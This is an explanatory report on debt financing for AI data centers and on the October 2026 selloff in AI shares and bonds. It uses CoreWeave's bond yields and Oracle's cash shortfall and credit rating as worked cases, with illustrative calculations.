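# Oracle, SoftBank and Big Tech borrowing for AI in the October 2026 market selloff

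## How AI data centers are financed and how lenders show doubt

A data center is a building or campus that houses computer servers and their power and cooling equipment. In 2026 technology companies borrowed hundreds of billions of dollars to build data centers for artificial intelligence (AI). Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reported a November estimate by the Bank of England that bond sales by the largest cloud companies alone would exceed $305 billion for the year, more than twice the 2025 total. By October lenders and shareholders had begun to doubt whether borrowers would repay some of this debt on time, and the prices of many AI companies' shares and bonds fell.

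Lenders' doubts about a company usually show in market prices well before it misses a payment. Understanding those prices requires knowing who owes money to whom and how bonds, loans and credit insurance work.

### Years of spending before any rent

An AI data center costs $8 million to $14 million per megawatt of power capacity for the shell alone, and $21 million to $31 million with chips and servers, according to *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026), a market guide by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. An equipped campus of one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) would therefore cost $21 billion to $31 billion. Estimates of the building's share differ. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), uses a rule of thumb of one quarter for the building and three quarters for the equipment. Cleary Gottlieb assigns 30% to 50% to the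 physical and electrical works.

Very little of this money comes back until the machines run, and the developer must first buy land, get permits, secure electricity and build. Securing electricity alone can take years. According to Cleary Gottlieb, projects built in 2022 took five years to go from requesting a grid connection to commercial operation, compared with less than three years in 2008.

Interest accrues throughout construction, before the developer has any rent to pay it from. If a developer borrows $10 billion in even steps over three years at 7%, it owes roughly $1 billion in interest by opening day. Each further year of delay, for example from a late permit, adds at least $700 million.

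### Who owes what to whom

AI developers such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, need a lot of computing power and rent much of it from cloud companies. The largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, are Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft, Meta and, in most counts, Oracle. Newer cloud companies that mainly rent out computing power for AI, such as CoreWeave, are called neoclouds. Cloud companies own some of their data centers and rent others from landlords, who borrow from banks or investment funds to build them. When a data center is rented, the AI developer pays the cloud company, which pays the landlord, who pays the lender.

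This chain depends on contracts in which the AI developer agrees to buy computing power for several years. The cloud company adds the revenue it has not yet earned to its remaining performance obligations, or backlog. Even a huge backlog may contain no cash, and its value depends on how much the customers can eventually pay.

The cloud company signs a lease, often for ten years or more. Cleary Gottlieb notes that hyperscalers frequently accept "triple-net" leases, under which the tenant pays property tax, insurance and maintenance on top of rent. The lease lets the landlord borrow even if it has little money of its own, because lenders can count on a rich tenant's rent.

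This arrangement can fail in two obvious ways. If the AI developer cannot pay for its computing power, the cloud company generally still owes the rent. If the building is late, the tenant may have a right to cancel the lease, leaving the lender with a claim on a half-finished building designed for that tenant.

Investors watch Oracle because it has the lowest credit rating of the hyperscalers and has agreed to rent data centers that have not yet been built. Peck (2026), in *Oracle rekindles the data center debt risks*, described one in New Mexico whose developers used Oracle's lease to help raise about $18 billion in bank loans. Investors watch SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, because it has borrowed to buy shares in OpenAI. Much of Oracle's plan also depends on OpenAI's growth.

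### Where the money comes from

For years the big technology companies paid for their buildings and servers out of operating cash, the money left from sales after operating costs. Free cash flow is what remains after also subtracting capital expenditure (capex), the spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and servers. When free cash flow turns negative, the company has to cover the gap from savings, borrowing or new shares. Aldasoro and colleagues found that hyperscalers had historically carried much less debt than other firms, but that the size of AI investment was pushing them to borrow more.

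Most of the outside money has come from company bonds. A bond is a loan divided into tradable pieces, on which the company promises to pay fixed interest, called the coupon, and to return the face value on a set date. Bondholders have a claim on the whole company, so a hyperscaler with a profitable advertising or software business can borrow cheaply even for a data center that may disappoint. Most hyperscaler bonds run for more than five years, according to BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). The likely reason, according to De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls in *How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates*, is that owners of long-lived assets prefer to fix their interest bill for a long term. But while companies write off buildings and electrical equipment over 10 to 15 years or more, they write off chips over five or six, so a 30-year bond that pays for chips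 lasts several times as long as they do.

For a project loan, the landlord instead sets up a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company that owns one project and borrows against it. In the textbook version, lenders can seize the project if the SPV fails but cannot pursue its owners' other property. Foley & Lardner's *Financing the Data Center Boom* cautions that data-center loans do not always work this way, and reports that SPVs often borrow 60% to 80% of a project's cost. Lenders to an unfinished building look closely at the tenant. *Hyperscaler Data Centers* (Messina, Moniri and colleagues, 2025) says they examine the tenant's credit, the expected rent and the tenant's rights to end the lease, as well as the developer's record and the construction contracts.

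These construction loans typically last three to five years. Borrowers then aim to replace them with cheaper long-term debt, since a finished building with a paying tenant is much safer to lend against. If rent starts much later than planned, the construction loan may fall due before the project is something a long-term lender wants to refinance.

Banks share this business with private credit funds, which lend directly to borrowers and usually hold the loan until it matures. White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds* estimates that the funds' loans typically cost 1.5 to 2 percentage points a year more than a bank's construction loan. But the funds accept more complicated arrangements. In a common one, a hyperscaler takes a minority stake in a joint venture, a private credit firm takes the majority, and the joint venture owns the SPV that holds the land, buildings and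 servers. The hyperscaler then rents the data center, and most of the debt stays off its balance sheet.

The remaining source of funding is new shares. A company never has to repay the money it raises this way, so selling shares suits AI developers that spend more than they earn. But new shares dilute existing owners, leaving them with a smaller percentage of the company. Aldasoro and colleagues judged share sales a poor fit for slow, expensive building projects because AI share prices swing widely and companies can sell on good terms only for short periods.

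### Price, yield and spread

Once a company has sold a bond, investors trade it among themselves, and its price changes while its payments stay the same. An investor who pays $77 for a bond with a face value of $100, a 6% coupon and 29 years left receives $6 a year, or 7.8% of the purchase price, and $100 when the bond matures. Spread over 29 years, the $23 gain raises the annual return, called the bond's yield, to about 8.1%. Peck reported in September 2026 that Oracle bonds due in 2055 were trading at that price, 77 cents on the dollar.

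Bond prices and yields move in opposite directions, and a given change in yield moves the price of a longer bond more. A 6% bond with only five years left would yield the same 8.1% at a price of about 92 cents on the dollar.

A bond's price can fall even when lenders still trust the borrower. All bonds compete with US government bonds, called Treasuries, which investors treat as free of default risk. When Treasury yields rise, older bonds with fixed coupons lose value, however sound the company that issued them. In 2026 the yield on 10-year Treasuries passed 5.3%, the highest since 2002, according to The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026).

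Investors isolate doubt about a borrower by looking at the spread, the extra yield its bond offers over a safe bond of similar length. They measure it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. When Meta sold a 30-year bond in October 2025, IESE Insight recorded a spread of 98 basis points, so lenders wanted an extra 0.98 percentage points a year for taking Meta's risk instead of the government's.

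Suppose the 6% bond first sold at full price when comparable Treasuries yielded 4.7%, a spread of 130 basis points. If Treasury yields rise to 5.5% and lenders think no worse of the company, the bond should yield 6.8% and trade near 90 cents. At 77 cents, it yields 8.1%, and the spread has doubled to 260 basis points. In this invented example, about 10 cents of the fall comes from higher interest rates and about 13 cents from lenders' increased doubt about the borrower. Reports of a bond's collapse tend not to separate the two.

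### Ratings and loans below par

Rating agencies such as S&P and Moody's grade borrowers on their ability to repay. S&P's grades run from AAA down through AA, A and BBB to BB and below, with plus and minus signs for finer steps. BBB- is the lowest investment-grade rating, and anything below it is speculative grade, or junk.

A downgrade from BBB- to BB+ reflects a small change in the estimated risk of default, but it turns investment-grade debt into junk. Many investors cannot buy junk bonds under their own rules, as the Review of Finance's *Corporate Credit Risk Premia* explains, so fewer buyers have to absorb more risk. After a downgrade, some holders sell quickly and new buyers are slow to replace them. The price can therefore fall by more than the change in the company's finances would justify, and it can start falling when a downgrade is only a possibility. Most hyperscalers are rated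 A or AA, several steps above junk, but Oracle is rated BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating.

Bank loans usually have a floating interest rate, which resets every few months in line with market rates. When market rates rise, the lender soon collects more interest, so the rise alone should not reduce the loan's value as it would a fixed-coupon bond's. A sound floating-rate loan should therefore trade close to 100 cents on the dollar, known as par. If buyers will pay only 95 cents for a loan with four years left, they are asking for roughly 1.5 percentage points a year on top of the agreed interest, which general interest rates cannot explain.

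Banks that arrange a large construction loan usually plan to sell pieces of it to other investors and lend again. If the loan's price falls below par, the bank takes a loss on each piece it sells, and if it waits for a better price, it has less room to lend to the next project. A discount raises the cost of the next data center even when it results only from a glut of similar loans or a seller in a hurry.

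### Insurance against default

A credit default swap (CDS) is a contract that pays out if a named borrower defaults. It commonly lasts five years. Suppose a CDS covers $100 million of a company's debt at a price of 300 basis points, or 3% a year. The buyer pays the seller $3 million each year, usually in quarterly installments. If the company defaults and its bonds are then worth 40 cents on the dollar, the seller pays the buyer the other 60 cents on the dollar, or $60 million. The bonds' value after default as a share of face value, here 40%, is called the recovery rate.

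From this an estimate of the chance of default follows. For the seller to break even over a year, the probability of default times $60 million must equal $3 million, so the probability must be 5%. Bomfim (2022), in *Credit Default Swaps*, derives the general rule for a simplified one-year contract:

annual default probability ≈ spread / (1 − recovery rate)

A spread of 300 basis points and a 40% recovery rate imply a yearly default risk of 0.03 / 0.60, or 5%. A borrower with that risk every year has about a 77% chance (0.95^5) of avoiding default for five years, and so about a 22.6% chance of defaulting. The recovery rate is a guess, and the result is sensitive to it. At 20% recovery, the same spread would imply a yearly risk of only 3.75%.

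Even with the right recovery rate, the formula overstates the probability of default. CDS sellers charge extra because companies tend to default in bad times, when the sellers are losing money elsewhere too. *Corporate Credit Risk Premia* (Berndt, Douglas and colleagues, 2018), the research behind the journal's summary, measured this extra charge by comparing CDS prices for 505 American companies between 2002 and 2015 with separate estimates of their default losses. For companies rated Baa, Moody's equivalent of BBB, the median price was 80 basis points and the median expected loss was 19, less than a quarter of the price.

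| CDS price (basis points) | Implied default risk per year | Implied risk over five years | Five-year risk if a quarter of the price is expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7% | 8% | 2% |
| 200 | 3.3% | 16% | 4% |
| 300 | 5.0% | 23% | 6% |
| 400 | 6.7% | 29% | 8% |

*All rows use a 40% recovery rate.*

Expected losses don't always make up a quarter of the CDS price. Among the technology companies in the sample, they made up about half, which would put the five-year default risk at a price of 300 basis points near 12%. The extra charge above expected losses also grows in a panic. From 2007 to 2008, the median CDS price across all the companies tripled from 44 to 134 basis points, while the median expected loss rose only from 19 to 23. If a CDS doubles in price during a selloff, the increase may therefore reflect sellers' fear more than a change in the borrower's prospects.

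Hedging can also raise the price of CDS. A bank that has lent to an SPV with Oracle as its future tenant could lose money if Oracle cannot pay the rent, so it may buy CDS on Oracle as protection. Treasury & Risk (2025) reported that banks were doing this in late 2025. According to Oxford Law Blogs, a senior Bank of America trader attributed much of the demand for CDS on hyperscalers to bank desks that wanted to keep lending without breaching limits on their exposure to a single company. Other buyers had no Oracle loans. Treasury & Risk's *Boom in Oracle CDS Market Shows Investors Want Hedge Against AI Crash* (2025) noted that they wanted something that would gain value if enthusiasm for AI collapsed, and that few observers expected Oracle to default soon.

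Some of that demand is temporary. Morgan Stanley analysts cited by TechSpot thought banks might drop part of their protection after selling the construction loans. Comparing a CDS with the same company's bonds helps show whether hedging is driving its price. The CDS price and the bond spread should stay fairly close, because the seller of a CDS bears much the same risk as a lender. If the CDS price jumps while the bond spread hardly moves, hedging is a likely cause. Hedging is a much less likely explanation when both rise together and stay high.

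## The October 2026 selloff and the fall of CoreWeave's bonds

The US stock market closed at a record on October 6, 2026, and AI companies then led it down for the rest of the month. The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy index of shares on the Nasdaq exchange, was 7.8% below its record close at the end of October, according to 凤凰网's *美股10月收官大跌* (2026), a Chinese market report. The index's combined losses on October 14, 16, 22 and 30 exceeded the whole decline, so it gained slightly over the remaining days.

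### The first week after the record

The month's first bad news came around October 8, when Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026) that OpenAI was selling much less than investors had thought. Stocks came under pressure that day, as dpa-AFX noted in *U.S. Stocks Show Notable Move Back To The Upside* (2026), but losses were small. The Nasdaq lost about 1.4% over October 7 and 8, then rose 0.6% on the 9th. The S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, also rose 0.6% that day, its first gain since the record, according to Altoona Mirror's *Street finishes record week with gains, others indecisive* (2026).

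Chip stocks did not share in the recovery, and the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index fell in every session from October 7 to October 14. The decline began the day after the record, probably before the news about OpenAI, so that news probably didn't start it but may have added to it.

On Monday, October 12, Hock Tan, the chief executive of the chip designer Broadcom, told a conference in Singapore that a shortage of capital could hold back AI construction more than shortages of chips, memory or electricity. He compared many AI investors to casino gamblers. His doubts are harder to dismiss because Broadcom sells chips for AI data centers, which gave him good reason to keep them to himself. The chip index fell 2.6% that day, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as tech shares slide* (2026), although eight of the S&P 500's eleven sectors rose. The Treasury market was closed for a public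 holiday, so interest rates are unlikely to have caused the fall in chip stocks.

Chip shares fell again on the 13th, while the Nasdaq slipped only 0.15%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end lower amid chip selloff* (2026) also reported that the hedge fund manager Paul Tudor Jones said he would bet against US stocks throughout 2027 because conditions resembled those just before the dot-com crash. Most traders were waiting for the September inflation figures, due the next day. Futures prices implied a 19% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates in October, and an 84% chance for December.

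### October 14

CoreWeave had grown from three data centers to 51 in four years, much of it on borrowed money. On October 13 the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya posted a chart on the social network X showing the yield on a $1.25 billion CoreWeave bond. The yield had briefly passed 15%. Elon Musk, whose company operates X, replied "Yikes." The chart spread widely, and *Shares of Oracle, neoclouds drop on CoreWeave debt concerns* (Deutscher, 2026) connected it to the next day's losses.

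On October 14 CoreWeave's shares closed 15.5% lower, their worst day since February. DigitalOcean, TeraWulf and Hut 8, which Deutscher groups with CoreWeave as neoclouds, each lost more than 10%. Oracle lost 8.8%. Some of the neoclouds' suppliers also fell, with the computer maker Dell losing 11.3% and the chipmaker AMD 5.7%. CoreWeave's bonds fell for a second day, with yields again above 15%.

In *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, Phillips and Peck (2026) charted CoreWeave bonds that mature in July 2032, a little under six years away. A hypothetical bond with that long left and a 9% coupon would yield 15% at a price of about 78 cents on the dollar. Treasuries yielded a little over 5%, so a 15% yield meant that lenders to CoreWeave wanted roughly 10 percentage points (1,000 basis points) a year more, the level at which traders commonly call a bond distressed.

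Assuming a 40% recovery rate, the CDS formula implies that this spread reflects roughly a 16.7% chance of default each year and 60% over five years. If only half the spread covers expected losses, as Berndt and colleagues found for technology companies' CDS, the five-year risk is closer to 35%. That is still very high for a company that needs to keep borrowing. John Atkins, who covers corporate bonds at the data firm PitchBook, told Phillips and Peck that investors disliked speculative debt that borrowers would have to refinance at punishing rates. Replacing $10 billion of 9% debt at 15% would cost a borrower another $600 million a year in interest.

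The fall in CoreWeave's bonds is a stronger sign of trouble than the fall in its shares. Lenders have the first claim on a company's value, and shareholders keep what is left. If a business is worth $80 billion and owes $50 billion, its shares are worth $30 billion, and a 6% drop in the value of the business cuts the share price by 16%. A heavily indebted company's shares can therefore fall that far on ordinary bad news, but its bonds should hardly move unless lenders have begun to worry about repayment.

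The September inflation figures also came out on October 14 and showed that consumer prices had risen faster than investors expected. The yield on 10-year Treasuries briefly jumped above 5.30%, and the S&P 500 fell 1.1% and the Nasdaq 1.9%. The Associated Press summary in ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 10/14/2026* (2026) attributed the stock losses to inflation, which made a rate increase more likely. More expensive borrowing could slow the construction of data centers.

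Phillips and Peck found the immediate cause of the day's selling hard to pinpoint. Inflation may well account for part of the Nasdaq's 1.9% fall, but it explains very little of what happened to CoreWeave. The company's bonds began to fall on the 13th, when Treasury yields were easing and the inflation figures were not yet out. On the 14th, Treasury yields gave back the morning's rise before the close, apparently because nervous investors were buying government bonds for safety, yet CoreWeave and Oracle still finished sharply lower. The jump in Treasury yields was also less than a tenth of a percentage point from the previous day's level, while CoreWeave's spread was about ten points.

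### Whether CoreWeave's backlog can pay its debt

CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, responded in a memo to staff that markets sometimes act irrationally and that the company's backlog "more than supports all of our debt obligations." According to Deutscher, the backlog was $104 billion in June and the company had about $50 billion in outstanding obligations. Webull, a brokerage, put CoreWeave's total debt earlier in the year at roughly $24 billion, so the $50 billion figure may include leases and other commitments as well as new borrowing.

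By Intrator's figures, customers have promised CoreWeave about two dollars for every dollar it owes. But to earn that revenue, CoreWeave must finish the data centers, fill them with chips and run them for years. The revenue must also cover electricity, staff and repairs.

CoreWeave spends much more than it takes in. In the first quarter of 2026, Webull reported, its operations generated $2.98 billion in cash and it spent $7.7 billion on property and equipment. The other $4.7 billion had to come from savings, lenders or shareholders. For the full year, it planned to spend about five times its 2025 sales. Net interest expense doubled from $264 million in the first quarter of 2025 to $536 million a year later, and management expected $650 million to $730 million in the next quarter.

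A borrower can run out of cash even when its contracts are worth much more than its debts. Suppose customers pay the $104 billion over five years, with smaller payments at first because some data centers have yet to open, and running costs take 40% of it. Suppose also that CoreWeave owes $50 billion at 10% interest and has to repay $10 billion a year.

| Year | Customers pay | Left after running costs | Interest and repayment due | Surplus or shortfall |
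|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6.0 | 15 | −9.0 |
| 2 | 15 | 9.0 | 14 | −5.0 |
| 3 | 21 | 12.6 | 13 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 27 | 16.2 | 12 | +4.2 |
| 5 | 31 | 18.6 | 11 | +7.6 |
| Total | 104 | 62.4 | 65 | −2.6 |

*Billions of dollars. Only the $104 billion backlog and the $50 billion of obligations are real figures.*

Over the five years, this hypothetical CoreWeave falls $2.6 billion short, but it would have $2.6 billion left over if running costs took 35% instead of 40%. Intrator's claim could therefore be true of the totals. The danger is in the first three years, when the company needs an extra $14.4 billion. It probably survives if lenders advance that money at 10%, but if they insist on 15% or refuse, it may default with most of its backlog still to come. Timing repayments to match customers' payments would remove much of this danger. But the table leaves out the cost of any chips and buildings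 CoreWeave still has to buy to fulfill its contracts, and the company's capital spending suggests that this cost is large.

Much of the backlog comes from Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. Microsoft and Meta have profitable businesses and can almost certainly pay. OpenAI still spends more than it earns, so its payments depend partly on investors continuing to fund it. Investors who had lost enough faith in AI to stop lending to CoreWeave would probably be reluctant to fund OpenAI too, so OpenAI's payments are least reliable when CoreWeave cannot borrow.

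CoreWeave is an extreme case. Luis Alvarado of the Wells Fargo Investment Institute, whom Deutscher quotes, called its balance sheet "relatively bad" even compared with other neoclouds. Its trouble is weak evidence about Microsoft or Amazon, but better evidence about how lenders treat a company that must borrow each year to deliver what it has already sold.

### From October 15 to the end of the month

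Share prices steadied on October 15, when the Nasdaq rose 0.1%. On October 16, the Nasdaq fell 2.1% and the S&P 500 fell 1.1%, ending the worst week for both since June, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 10/16/2026* (2026). The Nasdaq lost 4.5% over the week, while the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies with fewer AI shares, gained 0.7%. CBS News' *Tech stocks tumble as AI debt fears rattle Wall Street* (2026) attributed the pressure on technology companies to heavy borrowing for AI and said neoclouds were hit especially hard.

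Goldman Sachs strategist Louis Miller raised the same worry in a weekly note, which 许 reported on in *高盛抛出“惊悚图表”*. Miller wrote that spreads on hyperscalers' debt were at their widest of the year and that CDS prices on hyperscalers had just hit a record. When spreads were last near that level, in July, the companies' shares were about 15% cheaper. He concluded that either bond investors were too pessimistic or the shares had about 15% further to fall.

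One earlier episode is weak support for a forecast like that. Spreads can widen because companies are selling a lot of bonds at once, and hedging by banks can raise CDS prices. These factors may explain some of the gap between bonds and shares. Miller's figures for neoclouds are harder to explain this way. Their shares had lost 24.8% in five days, and 7 of the 20 junk-rated bonds for AI data centers relied on CoreWeave as the only tenant.

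Miller traced the strain to capital expenditure (capex). Hyperscalers' capex in the third quarter of 2026 was 116% higher than a year earlier, and analysts expected its growth to slow to about 20% by the end of 2027, though spending would still rise every year. When a cloud company buys $10 billion of chips, the chipmaker books the whole sale at once, while the buyer spreads the cost over five or six years. If both companies are in the S&P 500, a surge in capex raises the index's total profits at first and reduces them later. Goldman estimated that hyperscalers' capex, after subtracting depreciation, would add about 11 percentage points to the growth of S&P 500 earnings per share in 2026 and 7 in 2027, then subtract 1 in 2028.

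Miller thought investors were moving money from AI companies into other shares, and he did not predict a general crash. Trading the next week supported this view. The Nasdaq gained 2.2% from October 19 to 21, then lost 2.6% on the 22nd, more than on either bad day of the week before. Most US stocks rose that day, and Treasury yields fell sharply, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026).

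AI shares briefly recovered early in the last week of October, after Anthropic, an AI developer that competes with OpenAI, published a filing for its planned share sale that showed rapidly growing revenue. Then Alphabet, Amazon and Intel reported their results. Lang and Uberti (2026) reported in *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper* that growth in Google's search advertising had slowed, partly because users were turning to its AI search mode. Alphabet had also used up more cash over the summer than in the spring. Its shares fell more than 12% on October 29, their worst day on record.

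After trading ended that day, Amazon reported revenue and profit below analysts' forecasts and a large negative free cash flow. Intel's quarterly profit beat forecasts, but the company expected weak personal computer sales and gave a disappointing forecast for the next quarter. Intel's shares fell 28.6% on October 30, the most since 1974, while Amazon's fell only 1.4%, according to AP's *Why Wall Street tumbled to its worst day since June* (2026). The Nasdaq lost 2.9% and finished its worst month in more than a year. Over the month, the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the exchange, fell 6.7% and its members lost about $2 trillion in market value, according to APA's *US-Börsen tiefrot* (2026). The chipmakers' index fell more than 15%.

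| Date | Nasdaq close | Nasdaq | S&P 500 | Dow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 9 | 27,366 | +0.6% | +0.6% | +0.8% |
| October 12 | 27,246 | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.4% |
| October 13 | 27,204 | −0.2% | 0.0% | −0.3% |
| October 14 | 26,693 | −1.9% | −1.1% | −0.1% |
| October 15 | 26,713 | +0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| October 16 | 26,140 | −2.1% | −1.1% | −0.3% |
| October 22 | 26,009 | −2.6% | −1.2% | 0.0% |
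| October 30 | 25,437 | −2.9% | −1.8% | −1.1% |

*Closing figures and daily changes from AP and Xinhua reports. The October 15 row follows from the figures for the days on either side.*

### Four explanations

Journalists gave a reason for every fall, but the reasons varied. AP's reports cited inflation on October 14, doubts about how long the AI boom would last on October 16, high interest rates on October 22 and excessive share prices on October 30. CBS News blamed debt for the October 16 fall. Nobody can ask every seller why they sold, but an explanation can be tested by working out what else should have happened if it were right and checking whether it did.

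Rising interest rates could explain the fall in AI shares on the morning of October 14, when Treasury yields rose, but not the falls on October 22 and 30, when yields fell too. The 10-year yield dropped from above 5.30% earlier in October to 4.93% at the end of the month, and the Federal Reserve left its own rate unchanged in the last week, yet the Nasdaq had its worst day on the 30th.

High interest rates probably made investors less willing to tolerate heavy borrowing throughout the month, even though changes in rates do not match most of the bad days. Yields may have fallen because shares did, as frightened investors moved into Treasuries, and a yield of 4.93% still makes borrowing expensive for a company that needs billions. If the Treasury yield falls by 0.4 percentage points and the company's spread rises by 0.6, its new debt costs 0.2 points more.

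Debt is the best explanation for the selloff in the middle of October, because the heaviest borrowers' shares fell most and their spreads widened between October 12 and 16. On October 14, CoreWeave's shares fell about eight times as far as the Nasdaq and Oracle's more than four times as far, while the Dow hardly moved. Hyperscalers' spreads reached their widest of the year around the same time. Debt explains chipmakers' losses less directly, since they borrow less and mostly sell to the borrowers. But they would lose orders if lenders stopped funding data centers, as Tan had warned.

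Weak revenue is a plausible explanation for October 8 and the last two days of results, with reservations. Alphabet is the clearest case, because its main business slowed while its spending rose. Intel's results are much weaker evidence about demand for AI. Its trouble was in personal computers, whose sales suffered partly because AI data centers had driven up the price of memory chips. Most companies were doing well. Of the 299 S&P 500 companies that had reported by October 30, 82% beat profit forecasts, according to 凤凰网, and analysts expected profits for the quarter to be 31.6% higher than a year earlier. Anthropic's revenue was also rising sharply. Investors seem to have doubted whether revenue would grow fast enough to justify the spending, rather than whether there were enough customers.

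The idea that prices had risen too far helps explain why shares fell even after good news. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC raised its forecast for the year in mid-October and its shares still fell 2.3%, as 许 noted. Intel lost more than a quarter of its value after reporting quarterly results that beat expectations. When a share price already assumes years of rapid growth, a modest disappointment about the future can outweigh a good result today. High prices made the falls larger, but that explanation fits every bad day, so something else must have determined when the falls came.

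Some of these causes cannot be separated. High interest rates hurt most when a company has a lot of debt to refinance, so investors who feared high rates usually had reason to fear debt too. Alphabet and Amazon each reported disappointing business and heavy cash use on the same day, and the change in each share price combines investors' reactions to both. A company whose revenue grows too slowly to pay for construction has to borrow the difference, so a worry about revenue becomes a worry about debt. Other events could also have contributed to the selling on October 30. Thieves had just taken more than $6 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, and midterm elections were four days away. The theft clearly hurt cryptocurrency companies, whose shares fell by up to 10.6%, but nobody can say how much it added to the selling elsewhere.

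### November and early December

Investors soon had another reason to sell. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 3 elections, and many of the winners had promised to restrict data centers. On November 5 the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the Nasdaq-100 fell 6.4%, according to 华尔街见闻's *美股科技股重挫后，高盛称AI债务供给压力正在信用市场累积* (2026). Lenders had already been growing warier, and on November 4 spreads on investment-grade dollar bonds were within 4 basis points of their March high. The S&P 500 rose 2.5% in the week to November 13, its first weekly gain since early October, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Street notches winning week after series of turbulent days* (2026). After another drop on December 4, the Nasdaq stood at 24,187, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (December 2026). That was about 5% below its level at the end of October and 12% below its record.

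## Oracle's debt, cash shortfall and credit rating

Oracle made a profit of $17.1 billion in the fiscal year that ended on May 31, 2026, yet it has the lowest credit rating of the hyperscalers. It already had a lot of debt before the AI boom, and it has since spent far more on data centers than its older business can pay for.

### From databases to data centers

Oracle grew rich by selling database software to large organizations, which then pay it every year for updates and technical help. These support fees came to $19.8 billion in fiscal 2026. Providing support requires little construction, and customers rarely stop paying for it because moving a large database to another company's software is slow and risky.

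Lenders usually let a company with such steady income borrow heavily. By May 2025, before most of its spending on AI, Oracle owed $92.6 billion, according to its annual report to US regulators, *Form 10-K* (2026). It had also spent so much buying back its own shares that in May 2023 its equity, the book value of its assets minus everything it owed, was only $1.6 billion.

Oracle signed several large cloud contracts, and its backlog rose from $138 billion to $638 billion during fiscal 2026. It raised capital spending from $21.2 billion to $55.7 billion to fulfill them. Its operations brought in $32.0 billion, so free cash flow was −$23.7 billion. Oracle covered the gap mainly by selling $43 billion of bonds.

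Oracle's profits kept rising because it had yet to subtract most of its recent capital spending from them. From June to August 2026, its capital expenditure was $28.5 billion, while it subtracted $3.2 billion for depreciation. Depreciation will rise as Oracle subtracts more of this spending, and that will hurt profits unless revenue from the new data centers grows quickly enough to offset it.

### The accounts for June to August 2026

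Oracle (2026) published its latest quarterly accounts on September 10. They cover the first quarter of fiscal 2027.

| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | June–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 57.4 | 67.4 | 19.3 |
| Net income | 12.4 | 17.1 | 4.8 |
| Operating cash flow | 20.8 | 32.0 | 23.1 |
| Capex | 21.2 | 55.7 | 28.5 |
| Free cash flow | −0.4 | −23.7 | −5.4 |
| Borrowings at end of period | 92.6 | 129.5 | 125.3 |
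| Cash and securities at end of period | 11.2 | 31.9 | 37.1 |
| Backlog at end of period | 138 | 638 | 664 |

*Billions of dollars.*

Oracle's cash rose and its debt fell during the quarter, even though it spent more than ever on construction. Two large payments explain most of this apparent improvement.

Customers paid Oracle $11.4 billion for computing power so far in advance that accounting rules treat the money partly as a loan to Oracle. Oracle won't have to return the money if it delivers the computing power, but it can't collect payment again when it does. Without these prepayments, operating cash flow would have been $11.7 billion and free cash flow −$16.8 billion. Operating cash flow would still have been 44% higher than a year earlier, when Oracle received no such prepayments.

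Oracle also raised $19.9 billion from shareholders through an "at-the-market" program, in which a company gradually sells new shares at the market price. At the late-July price of about $125 a share, raising $20 billion takes 160 million new shares, or 5.6% of the number outstanding in June. If the price falls, Oracle must sell more shares to raise the same amount, leaving existing shareholders with a smaller percentage of the company.

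Oracle can easily pay its interest for now, since its operating income in the quarter was 4.7 times its interest expense. But its debt is high relative to its earnings. The journalist Vidya Ranganathan calculated that in May the debt was about 4.3 times EBITDA (yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization). A ratio above 4 is a sign of strain, and the ratios at Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are below 1.

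### How much Oracle must raise in fiscal 2027

Oracle plans capital spending of $90 billion to $95 billion in fiscal 2027. In July, S&P forecast negative free cash flow of about $42 billion for the year, nearly double its previous forecast (Quirke, 2026, *Oracle Is One Step From Junk*).

Oracle's own guidance implies a smaller gap. Its chief financial officer, Hilary Maxson, promised on the September call with analysts that the net cash cost of capex would be no more than $70 billion, according to 华尔街见闻. Customers' prepayments and short-term financing would cover the rest. If operating cash flow without prepayments grows 44% over the whole year, as it did in the first quarter, it will reach $39.5 billion and leave a gap of $30.5 billion.

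| | With S&P's July forecast | With Oracle's September guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall after capex | 42.0 | 30.5 |
| Dividends at the first-quarter rate | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Debt due within the year | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Total needed | 55.5 | 44.0 |
| Raised from new shares by August | −19.9 | −19.9 |
| Still needed | 35.6 | 24.1 |

*Billions of dollars, for the year to May 31, 2027.*

Oracle began the year with $31.9 billion in cash and securities. If it raised no more money, it would end the year $3.7 billion short on S&P's forecast, or with $7.8 billion left on its own guidance. To end the year with as much cash as it started with, Oracle would have to raise another $24 billion to $36 billion. It also has a $10 billion bank credit line, which it had not drawn on by May.

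Oracle is therefore unlikely to run out of money before June 2027, even on the worse forecast. In its annual report, Oracle similarly says that cash, operations and existing credit will cover its commitments for at least twelve months, but that it expects capex to keep rising after fiscal 2027. It has also already used its easiest sources of money.

The $20 billion of new shares completed a fundraising plan that Oracle began in February. The company had already raised $25 billion from bonds and $5 billion from preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend and later turn into ordinary shares. It finished selling the new shares by the end of August, so it could not raise more money from the plan during the October selloff.

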